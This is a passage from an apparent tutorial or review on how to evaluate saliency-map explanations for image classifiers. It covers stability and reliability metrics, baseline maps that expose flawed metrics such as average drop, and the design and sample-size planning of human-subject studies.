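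$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}} \times 100\%$$

This score is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, so it is low if either is low. A constant map has perfect consistency but zero sensitivity, so it scores 0%. Noise scores well when SSIM measures only how much a map changes, but its low consistency brings this score close to zero.

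Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on five datasets and eight networks. The networks were two convolutional and two transformer designs, each with supervised and self-supervised pre-training. BlurIG and Guided IG are variants of Integrated Gradients that change the path along which it adds up gradients, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that changes its weights. The table gives each method's overall score and its results for a ResNet50 on bird species and a ViT-B/16 transformer on the small everyday photographs of CIFAR-10.

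| Method | Overall | ResNet50, birds | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% | 44.01% | 71.54% |
| BlurIG | 63.23% | 58.63% | 66.46% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33% | 60.05% | 66.68% |
| LIME | 60.11% | 55.50% | 63.85% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% | 52.38% | 61.00% |
| Guided IG | 54.73% | 56.50% | 55.72% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% | 40.74% | 59.11% |

Grad-CAM had the best COSE score in 65% of the 40 combinations of network and dataset, and BlurIG in 22.5%. But a method can score as high as 50% without distinguishing cases where the prediction changes from cases where it doesn't. Suppose its maps change by the same amount in both cases, with an average SSIM of $s$. Its consistency is $s$ and its sensitivity is $1-s$, so its COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which reaches 50% when $s = 0.5$. Grad-CAM's COSE of 64.66% is only about 15 points higher.

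Grad-CAM did badly on the birds, where species often differ only in small details. Its broad highlight tends to stay on the bird's chest, and Daroya and colleagues think such large highlights make small differences hard to see. The network mattered as much as the method. Grad-CAM scored 64.80% on the same birds with ViT-B/16. Every method had a higher average score on transformers than on convolutional networks.

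### When the network itself is fragile

A stability test assumes that the network treats the original and the disturbed image alike. If the network's answer changes, a faithful map should change too. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the assumption is often false, so a bad score may reflect a fragile network rather than a fragile saliency method. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to one CIFAR-10 photograph, the network misclassified about half of the resulting images. At 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

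Keeping only the images with the same predicted class is not enough for Kiourti and colleagues, because the network's score for that class may still have moved a long way. They count an image $\tilde I$ as similar to $I$ only if it is close to $I$ and the class score, before conversion to a probability, differs by at most $\delta$. Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average change in the map over such images:

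$$\text{OSR}(I) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde I}\,\big\| M(f, I) - M(f, \tilde I) \big\|_2$$

The method finds the similar images by training a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each original image needs a separate generative adversarial network, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

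They then compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the two had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity metric, which uses nearby training images, ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one. On the X-rays, it ranked Guided Backpropagation third for the good network and last for the bad one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on all three datasets.

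The criticism of existing tests is convincing, and anyone reporting stability should at least check how much the output changed. The case for replacing those tests with OSR is weaker. A ranking can be the same for every network and still be wrong, for example if it mostly reflects which methods produce larger numbers. Kiourti and colleagues' published examples also use $\delta = 5$, which is a loose definition of similar. If the other scores stay fixed, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's score cuts its odds against any other class by a factor of about 150.

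Even when two images get the same score, their maps may need to differ. A network might score two pictures of a husky identically but rely on the muzzle in one and the blue eyes in the other. A faithful method would produce different maps for them, and OSR would penalize it for the difference.

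## Testing whether a metric gives consistent results

Two standard metrics, deletion and insertion, can rank different methods first for the same prediction. When Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) scored four maps of one photograph in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Guided IG came first on deletion and BlurIG came first on insertion. The choice between methods matters because their maps differ so much. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the average correlation between two methods' maps was 48% for a ResNet-50 and 22% for ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network.

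Without true maps, nobody can check directly whether a metric measures faithfulness, so Tomsett and colleagues tested whether metrics are reliable, meaning that they give consistent results. A metric that gives inconsistent results can't be a good measure of faithfulness, though a reliable metric can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high.

### Three checks from psychological testing

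Psychologists can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either, so they check whether tests and examiners agree with each other. Tomsett and colleagues adapted their statistics by treating the network as the person being tested, each saliency method as a test, and each image as an examiner who administers all the tests. The metric does the scoring. This gives three checks:

- Agreement across images, or inter-rater reliability: does the metric rank the saliency methods in the same order on every image?
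- Agreement across methods, or inter-method reliability: if an image gets a high score with one saliency method, does it also get a high score with the others?
- Agreement between metrics, or internal consistency: do different metrics of faithfulness give similar scores to the same maps?

The check across methods is the hardest to interpret. A metric that depended only on the network's confidence, and not on the saliency map, would pass it perfectly, because every method would get the same score on a given image.

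Psychologists also give the same test twice to see whether the results agree. Tomsett and colleagues left out this check because their network and saliency methods always give the same result for the same image. Anyone evaluating RISE or LIME needs it, since both methods use random masks and can produce a different map on each run.

### Krippendorff's alpha

To measure agreement across images, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

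$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image, about 0 if the rankings are random, and negative if the rankings differ systematically. Researchers often treat a value below 0.65 as unreliable.

Suppose a metric ranks four methods on many images. Disagreement is the average squared difference between a method's ranks on two images, which is 2.5 for random rankings. If the order is A, B, C, D on half the images and B, A, D, C on the other half, two randomly chosen images have the same order half the time. Otherwise every rank differs by 1. The observed disagreement is 0.5, so alpha is $1 - 0.5/2.5 = 0.8$. If the order on the other half is D, C, B, A instead, the observed disagreement rises to 2.5 and alpha falls to 0. When all the methods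 are ranked on each of many images, alpha equals the average rank correlation between two images.

### One network and 10,000 images

For the experiment, published in 2019, Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four saliency methods:

- the plain gradient
- gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value
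- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score back through the layers and gives only positive scores
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks

The control was an edge detector. The metrics were AOPC, computed in both removal orders, and the correlation measure. For AOPC, up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels were replaced with either the dataset mean or random colours.

The table gives alpha for each metric, with 100 pixels removed for AOPC.

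| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without it | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | .48 | .22 | .37 | .13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | .24 | .28 | .23 | .28 |
| Correlation measure | .18 | .10 | .04 | .09 |

The highest alpha was 0.48, well below 0.65, and even that was inflated by the edge detector, which most-relevant-first AOPC ranked low on most images. Among the four real saliency methods, alpha was at most 0.37.

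The average rankings under most-relevant-first removal also changed with the replacement value. Gradient × input came first with the mean colour, and DeepSHAP came first with random colours. Least-relevant-first removal gave the same ranking with both values, but it reversed the most-relevant-first result. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient × input came last.

The reversal was partly due to negative scores. Gradient × input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, and least-relevant-first removal removes these first. Removing them should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left almost no room for a rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than random removal. So their poor results probably had as much to do with the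 network's high confidence as with the quality of the maps.

### A correlation of 0.77 that means disagreement

When checking whether metrics agree, it is easy to misread the sign of a correlation. For DeepSHAP's maps, Tomsett and colleagues report two correlations of 0.77:

| Scores compared | Better direction | Correlation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-relevant-first AOPC with random colours and with mean colour | higher, higher | .77 | agreement |
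| Most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first AOPC | higher, lower | .77 | disagreement |

A high AOPC is good in the most-relevant-first order but bad in the least-relevant-first order, so the positive correlation between the two means that the images where DeepSHAP did well by one order were mostly those where it did badly by the other. Reversing the sign of the least-relevant-first score, so that higher is better for both, makes the correlation −0.77.

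The correlation measure agreed weakly with least-relevant-first AOPC. Their correlations were between −0.09 and −0.22, and Tomsett and colleagues describe the two as slightly anti-correlated. But lower is better for only one of them, so a negative correlation means agreement.

Differences between the images may explain much of the 0.77 correlation between the two removal orders. Both scores measure how far the output falls, and on some images removing almost any pixels causes a large fall, which raises the AOPC in both orders. A tester can reduce this effect by subtracting the AOPC for random removal on the same image.

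### What low agreement means

A metric can have a low alpha without being faulty. If several methods are about equally good, their order on any one image will be close to random. Or one method may be best on photographs with plain backgrounds and another on cluttered ones. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the causes are hard to separate because the model, the saliency method and the metric are so closely linked.

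The 10,000 images were enough to estimate each method's average score very precisely, but scores varied widely between individual images. Whatever the cause, this means that knowing which method has the best average is little help in deciding which map to trust for the next photograph.

They tested only one model on one task, and say their results show that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise people developing saliency methods to use several metrics, because relying on one could be misleading, and to look for the sources of unreliability on a variety of models and datasets.

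### Comparing fourteen metrics

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics on nine saliency methods and three useless maps: random scores, edges from a Sobel filter, and a fixed blob in the centre of the picture. They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. To compare the rankings from two metrics, they used Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

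$$\tau = \frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

where $p$ is the number of pairs of methods that both metrics put in the same order and $q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.9 means that the metrics agree on 95% of pairs. Stassin and colleagues consider two metrics potentially redundant above this level.

| Pair of metrics | ResNet-50, ImageNet | VGG-16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
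| Two measures of how concentrated the scores are | .97 | 1.00 | .94 |
| Maximum and average sensitivity | .91 | 1.00 | .88 |
| Scrambling the weights and changing the class | .76 | .76 | .53 |
| Two correlation measures of faithfulness | .82 | .73 | not significant |

No pair of faithfulness metrics was significantly correlated in all three settings. These rankings came from scores averaged over 2,000 images, so noise from individual images doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

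The replacement value again had a large effect. Stassin and colleagues compared deletion with a monotonicity metric, which checks how consistently the output rises as more important pixels are added. Tau between the two was −0.67 with white pixels and −0.01 with values drawn from the image's own range. Even two deletion rankings that differed only in the replacement value sometimes had a tau below 0.2.

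Removing square patches was far more stable, with tau always above 0.85. This is perhaps because covering a whole patch destroys its content whatever the new colour. The results of patch removal therefore depend less on the arbitrary choice of colour, though this doesn't make the method more faithful.

### When a metric works like the method it scores

The largest comparison is LATEC, a benchmark presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024). It covers 17 saliency methods, 20 metrics and nine datasets of photographs, medical scans and other 3D data. It includes 7,560 combinations, with 50 examples scored for each.

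Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method were less spread out than random ranks. On images, they were in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, Score-CAM, gradient × input and DeepLIFT. Kernel SHAP's ranks were consistent mostly because most of the faithfulness metrics put it near the bottom. Disagreement between metrics was similar across networks and datasets, so choosing a different network is unlikely to reduce it.

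The most extreme case was LRP Attention, which makes saliency maps from a transformer's attention weights. On images, three faithfulness metrics ranked it first of the 17 methods, two ranked it 16th, and one ranked it last. Researchers could therefore call it the most or the least faithful method, depending on which metric they chose to report.

Klein and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by comparing how the metrics and methods work. Region perturbation replaces whole patches of the image, much as occlusion covers patches to make its maps. Tests that change a few pixels at a time gave occlusion much worse ranks on images:

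| Metric | What it changes | Occlusion's rank out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation | square patches | 3 |
| Insertion | small batches of pixels | 12 |
| Deletion | small batches of pixels | 15 |
| Pixel flipping | small batches of pixels | 16 |

Patch size can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion also ranked second and third on two correlation metrics that don't use patches. It may have ranked highly on them because its scores are drops in the model's output, and these metrics measure how closely a map's scores match such drops.

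Metrics that work in similar ways tend to agree with each other. Deletion, insertion and pixel flipping gave similar rankings, while ROAD's rankings were negatively correlated with theirs. ROAD was designed to correct a fault in such tests, so some disagreement could mean that the correction works, but the correlations alone don't show which ranking is right.

Nieradzik and colleagues propose a different correction, which hides evidence with an adversarial perturbation instead of painting over pixels. The perturbation is a tiny change to the image, computed from the network's gradient, that makes the network misclassify it. They then undo the change pixel by pixel in the order given by the map. The altered images stay much closer to ordinary photographs than painted-over images do. The group reports more consistent rankings across 15 combinations of dataset and network, and their metric was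 the only one to pass all their checks with useless maps.

Their metric ranked SmoothGrad first of 16 methods. SmoothGrad averages gradients, and the metric uses gradients to alter the image, so this may be another case of a method scoring well because it shares an operation with the metric. The consistent rankings don't rule this out, because the same bias would appear on every network.

### Consistent but probably wrong

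The three complexity metrics in LATEC are meant to measure whether a map is concise and easy to understand. They agreed almost perfectly with one another, but Klein and colleagues doubt their results. On images, the metrics ranked layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) first for simplicity and Grad-CAM 12th, although Grad-CAM's maps look more localised and less noisy than LRP's to Klein and colleagues.

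All three metrics treat the map as a list of numbers and ignore where the pixels are. They therefore score a thousand highlighted pixels scattered over a photograph as no more complex than a thousand in one compact patch. The metrics agree because they all ignore position, which probably matters a great deal to a person reading the map.

### Useless maps that score well

A more direct way to test a metric is to score a map known to be useless. If the map scores well, the metric depends on something other than what the network used.

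Average drop is the clearest example. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, multiplied the image by its map, so that only highlighted areas stayed bright, and measured how much confidence the network lost. If $y$ is the network's confidence on the full image and $o$ its confidence on the masked one, then

$$\text{Average drop} = \left\langle \frac{\max(0,\, y - o)}{y} \right\rangle \times 100\%$$

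where the angle brackets average over the images. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%, and lower is better. A companion metric, average increase, is the share of images on which confidence rises.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) tests Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method that gives a score of 1 to the whole picture except the top-left corner, which gets 0. Fake-CAM almost reached a perfect average drop. The table shows the results, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Score-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, weights each feature map by how much confidence the network gains when shown the part of the image that the map highlights.

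| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | **0.38** | **47.54** | 38.06 | 38.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.82 | 40.63 | 14.10 | 53.51 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | **13.33** | **54.16** |

Fake-CAM scores well because multiplying a photograph by 1 leaves it unchanged. The network receives almost the entire original image, so its confidence barely changes and the drop is close to zero. Darkening the corner still shifts the confidence very slightly, up on some images and down on others, which is probably why the average increase is close to half. Fake-CAM had the best average drop on all six networks tested and the best average increase on four.

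Average drop gives better scores to maps that leave more of the picture visible, which also affects comparisons between real methods. Poppi and colleagues measured each map's complexity by adding up its scores, and Grad-CAM++ maps were about twice as complex as Grad-CAM maps on this ResNet-50. Some of Grad-CAM++'s advantage in average drop may therefore come from highlighting a larger area. But Grad-CAM++ also beat Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion, so the larger area is unlikely to explain all of the advantage.

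Edge detection had the best least-relevant-first AOPC in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, for a different reason:

1. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, such as sky.
2. Least-relevant-first removal therefore starts with pixels from these areas.
3. Replacing a few of them with the mean colour removes little that the network needs.
4. The output hardly changes, which counts as an excellent result.

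The edge detector did badly when the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with the mean colour. Recolouring every pixel along an edge only changes the edge's contrast, so the network can still use the edge.

Stassin and colleagues also found that two faithfulness metrics, deletion and patch removal, ranked the random map well on ResNet-50. The scattered holes probably make the picture so unfamiliar that the network's confidence drops sharply. None of the study's faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three useless maps at the bottom.

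The table collects these maps, along with a metric that does detect each one.

| Useless map | Scores well on | Scores badly on |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | average drop, average increase | deletion, complexity |
| Empty map | complexity | average drop |
| Edge detector | least-relevant-first AOPC | the correlation measure |
| Random scores | deletion on ResNet-50, tests with scrambled weights | maximum sensitivity |
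| Fixed central blob | maximum sensitivity | complexity, tests with scrambled weights |

### A photograph at half brightness

Poppi and colleagues responded to Fake-CAM by combining average drop with two other measures. Coherency is the correlation between a map and a second map computed from the masked image. Complexity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, should be low. Their combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean

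$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Fake-CAM has the highest possible complexity, so its ADCC is almost zero. Domeniconi and colleagues found that a small change to the map avoids this low score. Their HalfCAM gives every pixel a score of 0.5, except for one pixel with a score of 0 and another with a score of 1.

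Multiplying by 0.5 produces a photograph at half brightness, which a classifier can usually still recognise. Suppose it loses 10% of its confidence. The map is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. ADCC is then

$$3\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{0.9}\right)^{-1} \approx 0.73$$

In Poppi and colleagues' experiment, Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on ResNet-50. Domeniconi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 ImageNet images and confirmed that HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

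*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, their paper from May 2026, proposes replacing average drop with ROAD. The new score is called ARCC:

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

HalfCAM gives nearly all pixels the same score, so their order is arbitrary and ROAD's two removal orders should have similar effects on average. If HalfCAM's ROAD score were 0.02, for example, its ARCC would be about 0.06. ARCC, unlike ROAD, also fell from 0.83 to 0.63 when Domeniconi and colleagues spread a compact highlight over a broad area.

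They then checked the metrics against known answers. On their pictures of shapes pasted onto *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, ARCC had the highest correlation with how well the maps matched the shapes. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. Average drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets.

There is a strong case for abandoning average drop, but it is less clear that ARCC improves on ROAD. Many of the pasted shapes are small, which gives an advantage to a score that rewards compact maps, and that advantage disappeared on FunnyBirds. ARCC also inherits ROAD's bias toward blurred maps. A small, fixed blob in the center of the image would be a harder test than the three useless maps Domeniconi and colleagues used. It would have perfect coherency and low complexity, and its ROAD score could be reasonable because photographers tend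 to put the subject in the middle.

The same paper uses ARCC to show that its own method, RefineCAM, improves on existing ones. RefineCAM multiplies maps from several layers together, which tends to make the highlights smaller. Part of its gain in ARCC may therefore come from the complexity term rather than from finding better evidence.

### Current practice

Average drop is still common five years after Fake-CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, an August 2026 review, lists average drop and average increase as widely used and notes that ADCC appears in recent comparisons. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the Fake-CAM problem and calls for better metrics, but its main measures include average increase and ADCC.

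*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) leaves out average drop and average increase because these metrics have a known flaw. It also scrambles the network's weights to test whether its maps depend on the model, since a map can score well on localisation and faithfulness when it hardly does.

*AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on recognising plant diseases, includes a random control map and checks 200 images for empty or uniform maps. It treats insertion and average drop as more informative than deletion when a leaf fills the picture, and the real maps scored better than the control on both. The control is sensible, but researchers should choose the metrics before seeing how their preferred method scores. Otherwise they may discard a metric that correctly gave a bad map a poor score.

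### Checks to run in an afternoon

Most of these checks need only a trained classifier, a few saliency methods and about 200 images. Scoring seven maps per image with 50 removal steps, two removal orders and two replacement values takes 280,000 runs of the classifier. A graphics card that processes 500 images a second would finish in under ten minutes, although slow methods such as RISE need extra time to produce their maps.

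1. Write down whether higher or lower is better for each metric, and reverse signs where necessary before computing any correlation.
2. Score random, edge-detector, half-brightness and central-blob maps alongside the real ones. If a useless map beats a real method, find out why before using that metric to compare methods.
3. Change the replacement value and compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau. With four methods there are only six pairs, so a single swap lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.
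4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha across images without the useless maps, which can inflate it.
5. Count how often each method beats its closest rival on the same image. A clear difference in average scores may come from a small number of images.
6. Run any method that uses random masks twice. If the two runs differ as much as two methods do, the comparison needs more masks or more images.
7. Note where a metric and a method use the same operation, such as covering patches, and check the result with a metric that works differently.
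8. Inspect the saved maps and curves. Klein and colleagues found that storing maps with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers could turn them into all zeros. They also warn that with only two classes, a deletion curve levels off near 0.5 instead of 0, so its area can't be compared with one from a task with many classes.

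## Running a study with people, and what it costs

Establishing that a saliency map helps anyone takes a study with participants, not just a functional metric. Researchers have to decide what to measure, whom to recruit, how many people to pay, what the comparison groups see, whether the map stays visible during the test, and how to screen out careless answers. A mistake in any of these decisions can make a useless map look helpful or hide a real benefit.

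Four studies provide most of the examples. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to test six saliency methods. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users and 11 experts to judge a classifier's answers. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation with 175 participants. Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict a simulated classifier's decisions from heatmaps whose accuracy the researchers controlled.

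### What to measure

| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust | rate statements about the maps or the model | a map can please people without informing them |
| Forward simulation | predict the model's output | they may rely on what they already know |
| Spotting errors | say whether the model's answer is right | they may recognise the object without the map |
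| Accuracy of person and model together | make the final decision with the model's help | the result depends on when people defer to the model |

Questionnaires are the easiest method to run, but their results are the hardest to interpret. Kares et al. and Baer et al. both took items from the popular Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Baer et al. note that nobody has validated the scale by the standards of psychological testing.

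Ratings also depend on how a map looks. For *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) paid 200 people to rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. Nobody rated any map below 3, although several matched the animal poorly. The raters were harsher on maps that missed part of the animal than on maps that highlighted the background. People who are more lenient about the background could easily overlook the highlighted snow in the husky photograph, which is what they need to notice.

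In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) report on a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where 20 researchers worked on reusable evaluation designs. They recommend measuring both how well people think they understand a model and how well they actually do, because a gap between the two can lead people to use the model too much or too little. They also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. To measure reliance, a researcher can ask for a participant's own answer, show the model's answer and record whether the participant switches to it, which is a good sign only when the model is right.

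Forward simulation comes closest to testing what a saliency map is supposed to do, since a person who understands what drives a model should be able to predict its output. It is still an imperfect measure of understanding. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' study predicted the classifier's output well but described the wrong rule when asked how it worked.

Nguyen and colleagues used the same answers to measure error-spotting and joint accuracy. Participants saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and said whether the label was right. Half of the ordinary photographs were ones that the network had misclassified, which is far more than it would misclassify in normal use. To estimate accuracy in normal use, Nguyen and colleagues sorted these photographs into six categories by difficulty and by whether the network was right, and weighted the results:

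$$\text{Accuracy} = \sum_b R_b \,\text{Acc}_b$$

Here $\text{Acc}_b$ is the participants' accuracy on category $b$ and $R_b$ is the category's share of the original dataset. Dog photographs that the network classified correctly with high confidence made up one sixth of the ordinary photographs in the study but 71% of the original dataset. A map that leads people to accept every label would therefore score much higher after weighting than the 50% it would get on the study's mix.

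### Who takes part

Colin and colleagues recruited experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Kares and colleagues wanted participants who might use saliency maps at work, so they chose graduates in information or communication technology, although about half of them had never used one. Nguyen and colleagues required only that lay users speak English as their first language. Their experts were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning.

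Prior knowledge is a problem with any of these groups. Most people can tell a husky from a wolf, and a good classifier usually can too, so a participant could predict the classifier's output by naming the animal and ignoring the map. To counter this, Colin and colleagues chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Anyone who just named the right animal would then score 50%.

Baer and colleagues showed participants artificial curves, so that no one could rely on prior knowledge. The simulated classifier sorted each curve by whether it had a small peak or valley added at a random position. But this task is unlike most real uses of a saliency map.

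A third option is to measure prior knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each question whether they already knew the class. On ImageNet, accuracy was between 0.5 and 6.4 percentage points higher for known classes, depending on which explanation people saw. The gap was largest for the group shown a map that ignored the classifier, perhaps because those people had the least other information to use.

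A classifier that is wrong half the time would spoil a study of trust. Stumpf and colleagues suggest about three mistakes in 20 images for a study in which experts correct a model, because people quickly lose trust in a system that keeps failing. But each participant then has only three chances to catch an error, so the study needs more participants to measure how well people catch errors.

### What the comparison groups see

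A study that shows every participant a saliency map can rank saliency methods but can't show that any of them helps. Kares and colleagues ran such a study. Their participants looked at maps for three photographs of a class and estimated how often the network classified that class correctly. The estimates were off by 18 to 21 percentage points on average. Such a network is right about 75% of the time on ImageNet as a whole, so someone who answered "75%" for every class might have done about as well without looking at a map.

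A second comparison group should see a control map, because people may try harder when they have something extra to look at, even if it tells them nothing about the model. Colin and colleagues used a map that marks visually striking areas of the photograph, and Nguyen and colleagues used a program that finds the main object. Neither method has access to the classifier being explained.

A study that measures joint accuracy also needs to compare it with the accuracy of the model working alone. Nguyen and colleagues had software accept each label if the network's confidence was above 0.55 for ImageNet or 0.50 for dogs. They also showed one group the confidence score without a map.

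Each participant should normally see only one condition, because a second look at the same pictures can change people's answers, as it may have done in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment. Separate groups avoid this but require more people.

The display also needs to be the same for every method. Kares and colleagues laid Grad-CAM's colours over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind LIME's maps and absent behind Guided Backpropagation's. They showed the original photograph above every map to compensate, but acknowledge that the overlay may partly explain why people did best with Grad-CAM.

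### Whether the map stays visible

Suppose a method highlights the top left corner whenever the classifier's answer is "wolf" and the bottom right corner whenever it is "husky". Participants who can see the map during the test will soon learn this code and predict every answer, without learning anything about how the classifier works.

Colin and colleagues prevented this by showing maps only during training. Participants then predicted the classifier's output on new photographs without maps. The last five training examples stayed on the screen so that participants had less to remember.

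Baer and colleagues kept the heatmap visible but made its position unrelated to the class, so it could not reveal the answer. The heatmap showed participants where to look on the curve, but they still had to see whether there was a peak or a valley at that point.

Hiding the map tests whether people have learned a general rule from a few examples. That suits an engineer who wants to know how a classifier will behave on new data. A radiologist would have the scan's map on the screen, so hiding it would test a skill the job doesn't require.

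### Screening out careless answers

Online participants earn the same whether or not they pay attention. Colin and colleagues screened them in three stages:

1. A practice session ended with five test images of cats, and participants had to predict the output correctly for all five on the first try.
2. A quiz checked that they had read the instructions, again with no second try.
3. Each of the three test sessions included one training image whose answer was still on the screen or a short scroll away. One mistake on these was enough for exclusion.

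After these and other filters, 723 of the 1,150 people remained. The results therefore describe fairly attentive people, and saliency maps might help ordinary users less.

Screening participants during the task can also bias the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues hid ten easy questions among the 40 that each participant answered, and required all ten to be right for ImageNet and eight for dogs. Participants answered these questions with the help of the explanation being tested, so a clearer explanation could let more careless people through, and the groups might no longer be comparable. Colin and colleagues' third stage carries less of this risk because participants could look up the answer whichever map they had seen.

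Screening people before assigning them to groups is safest, as Baer and colleagues did with a comprehension check. Before collecting any data, they also published their rules for excluding participants, which prevents researchers from dropping inconvenient answers later. No participant met the criteria for exclusion.

### How many people

The number of participants depends mainly on the smallest difference that the researchers want to detect. For two groups with $n$ people each,

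$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is that difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of participants' scores. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $z_\alpha = 1.645$ and $z_\beta = 0.842$. Baer and colleagues assumed $\sigma = 0.173$ and recruited 50 people per group, which lets them detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Since $\Delta$ is squared, detecting a difference half as large would take 200 people per group and four times the pay.

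The guess about $\sigma$ matters just as much. The standard deviation turned out to be 0.237 in the group with fully correct maps and 0.179 in the group whose maps were 85% correct. With so much variation, the comparison between these groups could reliably detect only differences of at least about 10 points. The observed difference was 6.6 points, and the result was inconclusive. Detecting a difference of that size would have taken about 125 people per group. A pilot study that gives a better estimate of $\sigma$ can therefore be worth its cost.

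Kares and colleagues planned for an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. Its effect size $f$ is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting $f = 0.175$ with three groups. If the three averages are evenly spaced, the best and worst groups differ by 0.43 within-group standard deviations. Kares and colleagues report needing 174 people.

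The standard calculation for a one-way ANOVA gives a much larger number. Power depends on $\lambda = N f^2$, where $N$ is the total number of participants, and three groups need a $\lambda$ of about 9.73 for 80% power at the 5% level. So

$$N = \frac{9.73}{0.175^2} \approx 318$$

or 106 people per method. With 174 people, the chance of detecting the effect would be only about 53%.

The figure of 174 may not be a mistake, however. Each participant completed 12 trials, and averaging them removes some of the noise. With $m$ trials per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between trials by the same person, the formula becomes

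$$\lambda = N f^2 \cdot \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For $m = 12$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the last factor is 1.85 and $N$ is 174. Kares and colleagues may have run this repeated-measures calculation and described it as a one-way ANOVA. If so, $f$ is measured against the variation between single trials, so the study was designed to detect a larger difference in people's average scores than a reader would assume.

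The same formula shows when longer sessions stop being worthwhile. With $\rho = 0.5$, going from 12 trials to 24 would reduce the number of people needed only from 174 to about 167, but would nearly double each person's paid time.

### Six methods in three scenarios

Colin and colleagues tested saliency maps in three situations where an engineer or scientist might want them:

- **Finding a bias.** The classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment.
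- **Learning an unfamiliar strategy.** The classifier separated leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape.
- **Understanding failures.** A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

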